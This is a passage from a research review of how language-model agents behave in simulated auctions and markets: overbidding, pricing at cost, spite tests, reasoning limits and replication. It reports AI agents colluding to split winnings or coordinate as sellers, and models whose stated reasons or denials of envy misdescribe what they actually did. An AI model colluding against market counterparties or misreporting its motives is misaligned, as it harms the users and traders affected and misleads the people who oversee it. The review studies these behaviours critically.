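Even if every label is correct, false disinterest is poor evidence of spite. A buyer who hides its interest hopes to face less competition and pay less. The seller earns less and a rival may miss out on an item it would have competed for, but the buyer benefits. Deception would suggest spite only if the bidder had nothing to gain from it, for instance if it praised a painting it didn't want so that a rival would overpay.

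Another of the study's findings makes the label uncertain. The models recognized masterpieces by sight but assigned them minimal value unless their provenance was documented, which raised the valuations by orders of magnitude. A model that shows no interest in an undocumented masterpiece may therefore be reporting its valuation honestly.

### The dollar auction

In some auctions, bidding more than a prize is worth can limit a loss, so it is not always a sign of rivalry. In the dollar auction, which *Bubbles are rational* (2013) traces to a 1971 paper by Martin Shubik, the highest bidder wins a dollar, while the runner-up gets nothing and still has to pay its last bid.

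Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents. One player has bid 95 cents and its rival has bid $1.

- If the player stops, it loses 95 cents.
- If it bids $1.05 and the rival stops, it pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses 5 cents.
- If it bids $1.05, the rival raises again and the player then stops, it loses $1.05.

Bidding $1.05 therefore saves 90 cents if the rival stops and costs an extra 10 cents if it doesn't, so the bid is worth making whenever the rival has more than a 10% chance of stopping. The rival then faces the same choice at $1.10, and both players can end up paying several dollars.

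Each of these bids hurts the rival, which was about to win the dollar and now stands to lose its whole bid. But a player with a = 0 would make the same bids, so escalation past a dollar doesn't prove that a player is trying to hurt its rival.

*Bubbles are rational* disputes some theorists' conclusion that rational players never open the bidding. Staying out can't be an equilibrium, because if everyone else stays out, a player can bid 5 cents and win a dollar. The paper also points out that rational escalation requires a game without a fixed end. If both players had a known limit on their money, they could work backwards from the last bid they could afford.

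At a hackathon in October 2023, Broadley and Huang ran 50 games between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo that could send each other messages, described in *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*. Bids rarely went above a dollar, whereas people often go higher. Twenty games never finished, mostly because the models kept talking without bidding. The player that moved first won 21 of the other 30.

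The prompt gave each model the primary objective of winning and allowed "collaboration, collusion, or deception". In 11 conversations that Broadley and Huang read closely, the models mostly tried to collaborate. In six of them, models tried to split the winnings, and two of those attempts succeeded. The cooperation was at least partly a response to the wording, because the prompt suggested making agreements, and the models played independently under earlier prompts that didn't mention communication. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also found that other models, acting as sellers, tended to cooperate when they could exchange messages.

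Broadley and Huang also played against ChatGPT themselves. It opened at 10 cents, kept raising until it reached a dollar, then stopped and lost its dollar. When they invited it to play again, it did the same. It seems to have followed the usual rule of never paying more than an item is worth. That is a bad place to stop in a dollar auction, because the money is lost either way and one more bid might win most of it back. When asked to think step by step, the model sometimes recognized the game and refused to play.

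If a model did bid well past a dollar, its earlier spending might explain that better than rivalry would. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, would keep investing in a failing division of a company, with no competitor involved. When the model decided alone, it was willing to cut its losses. It gave a division it had previously funded an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if the division was failing, and $14.41 million if it had done well.

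Pairs of agents behaved very differently. When two agents discussed the decision as equals, 99.2% of the pairs increased their commitment to the failing choice, compared with 46.2% when one agent was in charge. In another version, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and the model gave that division 69% of the new money. The executive also held stock options that depended on the division, so self-interest may explain part of that choice. But the results for pairs show that a model can persist with a failing choice even when it has no rival.

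### Sellers that charge no more than cost

A seller can hurt its competitors by charging too little. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models set prices in a simulated market called Bazaar. One language model competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. In each round, the model makes every customer a sealed offer of a product at a price. The product has three features, each at one of five quality levels. Each customer takes the offer with the largest difference between value and price.

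The model isn't given the customers' preferences. After each sale it receives only the winner's identity, product and price. Partway through, half the customers change their preferences without notice. The goal stated in the prompt is to maximize the model's total profit, not to beat the other sellers.

Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976 at its highest effort setting, and won 67.8% of the sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% but earned only $2,614. Ahmed and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower earnings to charging too little on sales it would have won anyway. Taking more customers from competitors while earning less resembles harming them at its own expense, but a seller that has to guess what its customers will pay can easily underprice without any wish to hurt a competitor.

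The effect of extra reasoning supports their explanation. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 won 36.2% of sales and earned $266. At high reasoning effort, it won 76.0% and earned $1,936. It took far more business from its competitors, but its own profit rose sevenfold. It also left more money uncollected on the sales it won ($5,058, up from $3,054), because it had become better at finding the right product than the right price. The best model earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made.

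Some offers look more suspicious. The models often priced the plainest product at exactly what it cost to make, so a sale would earn them nothing. Ahmed and colleagues sorted these offers by the reasons the models gave.

| Model | Offers at cost | Giving up | Exploring | Strategic | Unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,756 | 32% | 7% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 934 | 59% | 1% | 41% | 0% |
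| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 484 | 6% | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 188 | 7% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 2% | 18% | 6% | 39% |

"Exploring" means the model was trying to learn what a customer wanted, "strategic" means it chose the cheapest possible offer to avoid losses, and "unprofitable" means it expected to make little money. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such offers.

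None of the table's four categories is harm to a competitor, so the table can't show how often a model gave that reason. For the two Grok models and GPT-5.4, between 26% and 42% of offers fit none of the categories. The paper's main text also gives 32% as the strategic share for Opus 4.7, but in the table that figure is the model's share for giving up.

Most of these offers probably did little damage. The plainest product costs $70 to make, and a competitor's specialized product is worth about $11 to $13 more to a customer who likes its main feature. An offer of the plain product at $70 therefore wins that customer only if the competitor charges more than about $81 to $83. The competitors can make their products for $74.80 and start out charging $77.80, so the offer would usually lose and would mainly stop them from raising their prices very far.

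Bazaar also rejects any price below cost. This rules out the clearest form of costly harm, in which a seller takes a loss to hurt a competitor, though a seller can still give up a possible profit.

### Do the stated reasons explain the bids?

Classifying offers by their stated reasons works only if those reasons influenced the offers. Bazaar's required reply format puts the explanation after the price, so a model may be justifying a number it has already written. Some of the models reason before they reply, but Ahmed and colleagues couldn't use that text because providers don't reliably make it available.

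AucArena prompts models to give their reasons before their bidding decision, but they didn't always do so. When GPT-3.5-Turbo declined to bid on Equipment E, it stated its withdrawal in the first line and gave its analysis afterward.

A model's stated reason can also match its behaviour and still be wrong about the situation. In Bazaar, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 30 of 34 rounds with one customer before that customer's preferences changed and its usual offer stopped working. After five losses in a row, it decided that its competitors must have lower base costs, though all the sellers had the same base cost. It returned to its old product at the lowest price it could charge, and never won that customer back in 35 rounds. Someone who read only its explanation would think it was cutting prices to survive against cheaper competitors, when it was offering a product the customer no longer wanted.

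Researchers could test whether a stated reason affects a bid by inserting a sentence about making a rival pay into a bidder's plan and measuring whether its bids rise. Fish and colleagues used a similar method to test pricing plans. Without such a test, hostile words in a plan are weak evidence about the bid that follows.

### The closest tests of spite

No published experiment appears to test language-model bidders directly for spite. The closest is a game in *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, chose among four options that each gave points to the model and to a peer. The table shows one set of options and adds the range of a for which each option would be the best choice.

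| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Best choice if a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Option A earns a model the most points. Option B gives it one point fewer and its peer six fewer. Each model chose once with no information about the competition, again after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after being shown what the peer had supposedly chosen.

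Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others maximized their own points. The models mostly denied being envious when Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked them directly. Several then changed their choices when the researchers added competition or gave the peer more of the credit. So a model's description of its own motives predicted its choices poorly.

This comes closer to strong evidence than anything from the auctions, because the models gave up points to cause the harm. But the prompts described a 100-point evaluation and gave the size of each model's lead or deficit. They could reasonably be read as instructions to finish ahead, which would make hurting the peer part of the task.

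In one condition that helps with this problem, some models learned that they were too far behind for any option to close the gap. Giving up points to hurt the peer can't change who wins in that case, so it would be harder to explain as an attempt to win, though a model might still do it to lose by less.

The scoring has weaknesses too. One of its three parts measures only how few points the peer receives, so it counts harm even when the model gives up no points to cause it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also present the options in the table as a case in which a model increases its lead by taking more points for itself, but option A gives the model the most points and leaves it two points behind the peer.

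Results from other economic games suggest that models rarely pay to hurt someone, at least without a reason. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who rejects an offer therefore gives up money to deprive the proposer of theirs. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that three of the four models tested would accept less than people would, and that GPT would accept as little as $1 in all 100 simulations.

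When models do pay to harm others, they may be punishing unfairness. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), one player kept $18 and gave another $12. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3 paid $5 to punish the first player, although it had no stake in the division. The agent had an assigned personality with a strong moral identity, and it wrote that it wanted to uphold fairness. It had nothing to gain later from the punishment, but it presumably would not have punished an equal split, whereas a spiteful agent doesn't need unfair treatment to provoke it.

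Experiments on people offer a way to remove some of these other motives. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 pence that they could spend on reducing other people's bonuses, knowing that nobody would gain any money from it. An auction could offer the same choice once there are no more items to sell, by letting the loser pay $1 to destroy $5 of the winner's profit.

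For a language model, the result would depend on the goal in the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to maximize its own profit, paying that dollar would disobey it, so a refusal might show only that the model follows instructions. Under this goal, a better test is whether the model harms a rival when doing so costs it nothing. A bidder with a value of $40 that knows its rival will bid $60 earns zero whether it bids $40 or $55, but the higher bid raises the price the rival pays. If the model consistently chose $55 against a rival but not against a price set by a random draw, confusion about the rules would be unlikely to explain the choice.

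The second-price auctions that Shah and colleagues ran are a less precise test of spite, because the bidders didn't know how much the item was worth to the others. Spite should still have pushed bids above value, but most of the models that deviated from the correct bid went below it, whereas people tend to go above. Shah and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, which showed no sign of spite and bid almost exactly what theory prescribes for a bidder that cares only about its own profit. But the prompt had told it to care only about profit, so its bids don't show how it would behave with a different goal.

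## Do the results hold outside the simulation?

### Old models

Much of the evidence on how language models bid comes from models that their makers have since replaced. AucArena's seven models and the version of GPT-4 in Fish and colleagues' auctions belong to lines from 2023, and Shah and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-4 models. Cattle Trade used newer models, but cheap ones at low reasoning effort. Researchers have mostly tested stronger recent models in other kinds of market. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as sellers. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as traders. There are no known auction results for the flagship models released since.

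Current models probably no longer make some of the old mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo called a $15,000 budget too small for an item it valued at $11,000, and a current model is unlikely to get that comparison wrong.

A stronger model doesn't always trade better. Struski and colleagues repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. In this double auction, 11 buyers and 11 sellers post offers, and a trade takes place when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Each trader is given only its own limit, the most it should pay or the least it should accept. The limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 on each side, so in theory there should be six trades a round at $2, for a combined profit of $7.50. In the fifth and last round, markets of GPT-5.4 mini captured 91% of the possible profit, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for GPT-5.4.

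GPT-5.4's traders mostly improved on the best offer one cent at a time and waited for the gap to close. Rounds ended before many of them had traded, and longer rounds might have let more of them trade. Struski and colleagues also warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare large and small models.

A new version can also behave differently without being clearly better or worse. In the Bazaar pricing test, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a list of prices for each customer under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE". By Ahmed and colleagues' measures of behaviour, Opus 4.6 was more similar to its main rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro, than to its successor, Opus 4.7. A bidding habit found in one version may therefore be missing from the next.

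### Familiar auctions

Recent models know textbook auction theory, but they may still be unable to bid in a market that no textbook covers. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) classified 5,985 plans that four recent models wrote for auctions. In sealed auctions, 55% of GPT-5's plans consisted mainly of a formal argument that no bid beats one's true value, compared with 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36% of GPT-5 mini's and 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The share never exceeded 1.2% for any model family in the study's main experiment, which left out frontier reasoning models.

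A model that recites a proof can still bid correctly, and the correct bid is the same in a real second-price auction as in a simulated one. Recitation becomes a problem when a model applies a familiar rule where it doesn't hold. In Struski and colleagues' markets, whichever side made the first offer usually asked for some profit. When GPT-5.4's traders on the other side then made their own first offers, almost all of them offered exactly their limit. A buyer that values the good at $2.50 and offers $2.50 earns nothing if a seller accepts. Offering one's full value is correct in a second-price auction, so GPT-5.4 may have carried the rule over. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the traders that moved first didn't offer their limit.

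Researchers could test whether a model is reciting memorized answers by changing the rules slightly. Suppose the winner pays the average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. With three bidders and values equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, the equilibrium bid is 80% of the bidder's value, or $48 for an item worth $60. A model that repeats the textbook answer for a first-price or second-price auction would bid $40 or $60. A model that bids about $48 has probably worked out the answer, since it is less likely to have memorized this one.

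AucArena's goods are invented, but each item's value is a fixed multiple of its starting price, so any model that has seen the published materials can calculate the value.

### Choosing from a menu of bids

Even a model that knows the right formula may not choose the best bid. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models everything they needed to make that choice. Each model received its private value for an item and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. The prompt also gave the formula for expected profit, which is the value minus the bid, multiplied by the chance of winning. For an item worth $60, a menu might look like the one below, except that the models did not see the last column.

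| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 30% | $7.50 |
| $40 | 45% | $9.00 |
| $45 | 55% | $8.25 |
| $50 | 70% | $7.00 |
| $55 | 80% | $4.00 |

The best bid in this task is $40. Khaleti and colleagues chose the task because a simple calculator program would find that bid at once. If a model does worse than the program, misjudging its rivals can't be the cause, because both receive the same estimates.

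Khaleti and colleagues built 216 menus from the closing prices of 628 eBay auctions of Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches. They built another 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market in which 48 programs compete. They estimated the chances of winning from one part of each dataset and scored the bids on another. Each model saw every menu with the options in three different orders, so it made 648 decisions per market.

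The models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters and are all open, meaning anyone can download and run them. To control how much the models reasoned, Khaleti and colleagues made them produce a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text a language model generates one at a time, before asking for the letter of one option.

On the eBay menus, the calculator's bids earned 98.1% of the best possible expected profit, and random choices earned 71.1%. The main measure is the share of the calculator's lead that a model gains by reasoning:

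gap recovered = (q − q₀)/(q_calc − q₀)

DeepSeek-8B scored 77.5% without reasoning, 20.6 points below the calculator. With 768 tokens of reasoning, it scored 95.0%, closing 85% of the gap.

### How the study divides the loss

Khaleti and colleagues used code to read the models' written reasoning and find the cause of each wrong answer. They assigned each wrong answer to the first of four causes that applied.

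- **Not reached.** The model never worked out the profit of the best bid. In the example, it ran out of tokens before it got to $40.
- **Arithmetic.** It miscalculated, so that another bid seemed better than $40.
- **Cut off.** It had correctly ranked $40 first among the bids it had worked out, but it ran out of tokens before finishing the list and chose another bid.
- **Passed over.** It finished the list with $40 ranked first and still chose another bid.

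The table shows the results for eBay. The middle columns break down the remaining gap at 768 tokens by cause, and the last column shows what the models recovered when they could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Gap recovered, 768 tokens | Not reached | Arithmetic | Cut off | Passed over | Gap recovered, up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% | 99% |
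| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% | 100% |
| Granite-8B | 65% | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% | not tested |
| Phi-mini | 42% | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% | 91% |

Arithmetic errors explain little of the loss except in Granite-8B. For the other five models, they explain at most 17% of it, even if every value the code may have misread was actually a miscalculation.

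### Faults of the model and faults of the test

The 768-token limit caused much of the loss. When allowed to finish, DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models typically used between 980 and 1,390 tokens and matched the calculator almost exactly. The limit saved less than a cent per decision, while the smallest profit at stake was $1.75. Asking the models to end with a full list of profits didn't help, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's result by 22 points because the longer answers no longer fit within the limit.

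Another part of Phi-mini's apparent bad judgement arose because the researchers requested the option letter before the model had marked its reasoning as finished. The letter matched the choice stated in the model's reasoning only 57% of the time. When the researchers closed the reasoning section first, the match rose to 95%. The gap recovered rose from about 42% to 84%, and from 24% to 81% on the AuctionNet menus, so most of what had looked like bad judgement was a fault in the test.

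Khaleti and colleagues attribute two faults to the models themselves. Models passed over the option that their own figures ranked first, even after the researchers had closed the reasoning section. Their wrong answers were also disproportionately the highest bid available. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, 40% to 48% of the wrong answers on eBay were the highest bid, compared with about 18% if they had picked a wrong option at random. The options were listed in random order, so the bid's position doesn't explain this.

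Every bid on the menu was below the item's value, so none of these errors was overbidding. But because each winner paid its own bid, the errors cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. The percentages are based on pooled dollar amounts, so the expensive Cartier watches count most. Under eBay's rules, where the winner pays about the second-highest bid, the same high bids would have done no harm.

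For four of the six models, the two faults matter much less than this suggests. Once DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models could finish their reasoning, they made almost no costly errors on these menus, so they lost little by passing over good options. Granite-8B is the clearest case of a fault in the model, because it stopped on its own after about 560 tokens, never reached a limit of 1,024, and still recovered only 72% of the gap.

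Khaleti and colleagues caught many of the errors by flagging bids that disagreed with the profits in the model's own reasoning. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's choice raised the share of the gap recovered on eBay from 42–85% to 84–100%. Replacement assumes that a calculator can solve the problem, which wouldn't be true in a market with unknown rivals. Flagging needs no calculator, so an operator could still use it to choose which bids to review.

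Khaleti and colleagues expect real agents to lose at least as much as the simulated ones, because real decisions also involve budgets and competitors. They didn't test this, and it is doubtful because a real agent could use a calculator and a larger model might not make these errors at all.

The study implies that low scores in other auction tests can also come from the procedure. The 100-word limit on plans in Shah and colleagues' auctions and the low reasoning effort in Cattle Trade could both have caused mistakes that the same models would have avoided with more reasoning. Some tasks need less reasoning, though, such as second-price auctions, where the right bid takes no calculation.

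### Running AucArena again

Kuroki and colleagues compared the version of AucArena in their Shachi framework with the original program, using newer models in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite bid against two copies of GPT-4.1 Nano.

Over 30 samples for each version, the Gemini model's average TrueSkill rating was 27.2 in the original program and 26.2 in Shachi. Kuroki and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as unimportant. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 1.78 points, so the two versions met this standard for equivalence.

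That margin is generous, because TrueSkill normally starts every player at 25 and the model finished only about 1 to 2 points above that. The interval also excludes zero, which suggests that the model did slightly worse in Shachi. The result supports the rebuilt software as a reasonable copy, but Kuroki and colleagues compared only ratings, not bids. The comparison doesn't show whether newer models repeat Mistral-7b's overbidding or GPT-3.5-Turbo's early withdrawals.

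Another of their tests shows how much a bidder's performance depends on the software around the model. The test ran GPT-4o in AucArena with several agent designs. A design without memory scored 38% lower than the one made for the auction, though both used the same model. A developer who gives an agent poor records of past sales could therefore make a capable model look like a bad bidder.

### Rivals that don't make a market

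In many simulations, the rivals are copies of one model or programs with fixed rules. Copies share habits, so a market made up of them can fail in a way that a mixed one might not. When every trader was GPT-5.4, Struski and colleagues saw an average of 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, well short of six, because all the traders waited for someone else to give way. A single patient trader among impatient people might have done very well.

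Abognah and Basir (2026), in *BLAST*, simulated a market for the right to use radio frequencies. One seller offered 25 blocks of spectrum to three buyers who had $5,000 each, and agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four roles. In a separate run, simple programs played these roles. The programs normally made the equilibrium bid in both auction formats.

The table shows the combined profit of buyers and seller. In one scenario the buyers valued spectrum at $10, $15 and $20 per megahertz, and in the other they all valued it at $20.

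| Sale method | Different values: models | Different values: programs | Equal values: models | Equal values: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $2,775 | $2,800 | $4,050 | $3,975 |
| First-price auction | $2,600 | $2,775 | $3,525 | $3,975 |
| Second-price auction | $3,050 | $2,550 | $4,050 | $4,275 |

Abognah and Basir write in their abstract that language-model agents increased the system's welfare, meaning this combined profit. Their figures don't support that as a general claim. The programs did better in four of the six comparisons, and their six results total $20,350, against $20,050 for the models. Abognah and Basir report no repeated runs, so even the models' $500 advantage in one second-price auction could be chance.

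That advantage is also weak evidence of bidding skill, because the agents' instructions told them to bid near their true value in second-price auctions. The seller also differed between the runs, so better selling could have produced part of the gain. Since a model never bid against a program, the results don't show which would earn more profit if they competed.

Simple rivals are useful for research because a researcher can calculate the best bid exactly against a program with known rules, which is impossible against unknown people. Copies may also be more realistic than they seem, since a real auction could contain several copies of one model if many companies buy their bidding agents from the same few providers. The restraint that Fish and colleagues saw between two copies of GPT-4 would then matter. To learn which results depend on the mix of bidders, researchers would need to use copies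 in some auctions and different models, programs and people in others.

### Bidding without anything to lose

A language model doesn't lose its own money when it overpays. This is a serious problem for comparisons with people, who may bid more carefully when they can lose money. It matters less for predictions about commercial agents, which don't own the money they spend either. The user bears the loss, and the model's only information about it comes from the prompt and the account balance.

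Real money changes the conditions in which the model acts. Users choose the strategy and the amount at risk, and operators decide what the agent sees and how its orders reach the market. The best record of this comes from trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two systems built by one laboratory. One of them, DX Terminal Pro, ran 3,505 user-funded accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. In each account, an agent running on Qwen3-235B traded real ether, a cryptocurrency, in a market of 12 memecoins.

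The laboratory's later system, which ran from June to August, used mostly imaginary accounts of $10,000 with live prices. Its agents lost money and did worse than a benchmark for ordinary private investors. Neither system showed skill at predicting which way prices would move. Trading is only a partial guide to auctions, because a trader can usually buy at the going price, while a bidder has to decide how high to bid against rivals for a particular item.

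There is no known record of language-model agents bidding real money in auctions. Online advertising is the most obvious place to look, since programs already bid there automatically, but researchers in that field have reasons not to let a language model choose bids alone. *LBM* (Li, 2026), a paper written at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, cites the need for precise bids and models' lack of specialist knowledge. Li's system therefore uses one model to reason about strategy and another to produce the bid.

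*On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (2026) likewise found that a language model's numerical representation of text contains useful cues for bidding but can't replace ordinary numerical data. A commercial bidder that used both would differ greatly from the agents in AucArena, which turn a page of text directly into a bid.

### Three uses of the results

A researcher who wants models to stand in for human bidders needs data from people bidding under the same rules and with the same information. The models should make the same kinds of mistakes as people, not just match them on average. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, the models failed this test because they and people mostly erred in opposite directions.

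Struski and colleagues found a similar mismatch in how prices changed over time. They measured how far prices were from the predicted $2, as a percentage of $2. Among Smith's human traders, this gap fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the fifth. It fell from 27.6% to 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 20.1% to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 24.7% to 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Struski and colleagues advise researchers to check simulated people against human results wherever these exist. Upgrading the model can make the mismatch worse if the new model bids correctly where people make mistakes.

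Predicting how deployed agents will bid doesn't require human data, but the test has to include the whole agent, with the same model version, prompt, memory, tools and token limit it will have in use. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared several agent designs in live cryptocurrency and stock markets and found that the design affected results more than the choice of language model did. We would therefore learn little about a company's bidding agent by testing only the model it is built on, such as GPT-5.4.

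A company could first let the agent choose bids without submitting them, then compare those bids with actual sale prices. This would reveal overbidding and budget errors without risking money. It wouldn't show how rivals respond to the agent, so the company would next run the agent in real auctions with a small budget and compare the agent's profit with that of its existing bidder.

**Ranking models.** A simulated auction doesn't have to be realistic to rank models fairly, as long as each model gets the same rivals, rules and room to reason, and the auction is repeated enough times to separate skill from luck. Small procedural details can change the order. Phi-mini came last of Khaleti and colleagues' six models on the eBay menus when its reasoning section was left open, but third when the researchers closed the section before asking for the answer.

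A ranking meant to cover several markets has to be based on tests in more than one. In 50 days of live tests, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in others. High scores on LMArena, where people vote on which model gives the better answer, didn't guarantee good trading results either. An advertiser choosing between two models would learn more from a trial in advertising auctions than from their AucArena ratings.
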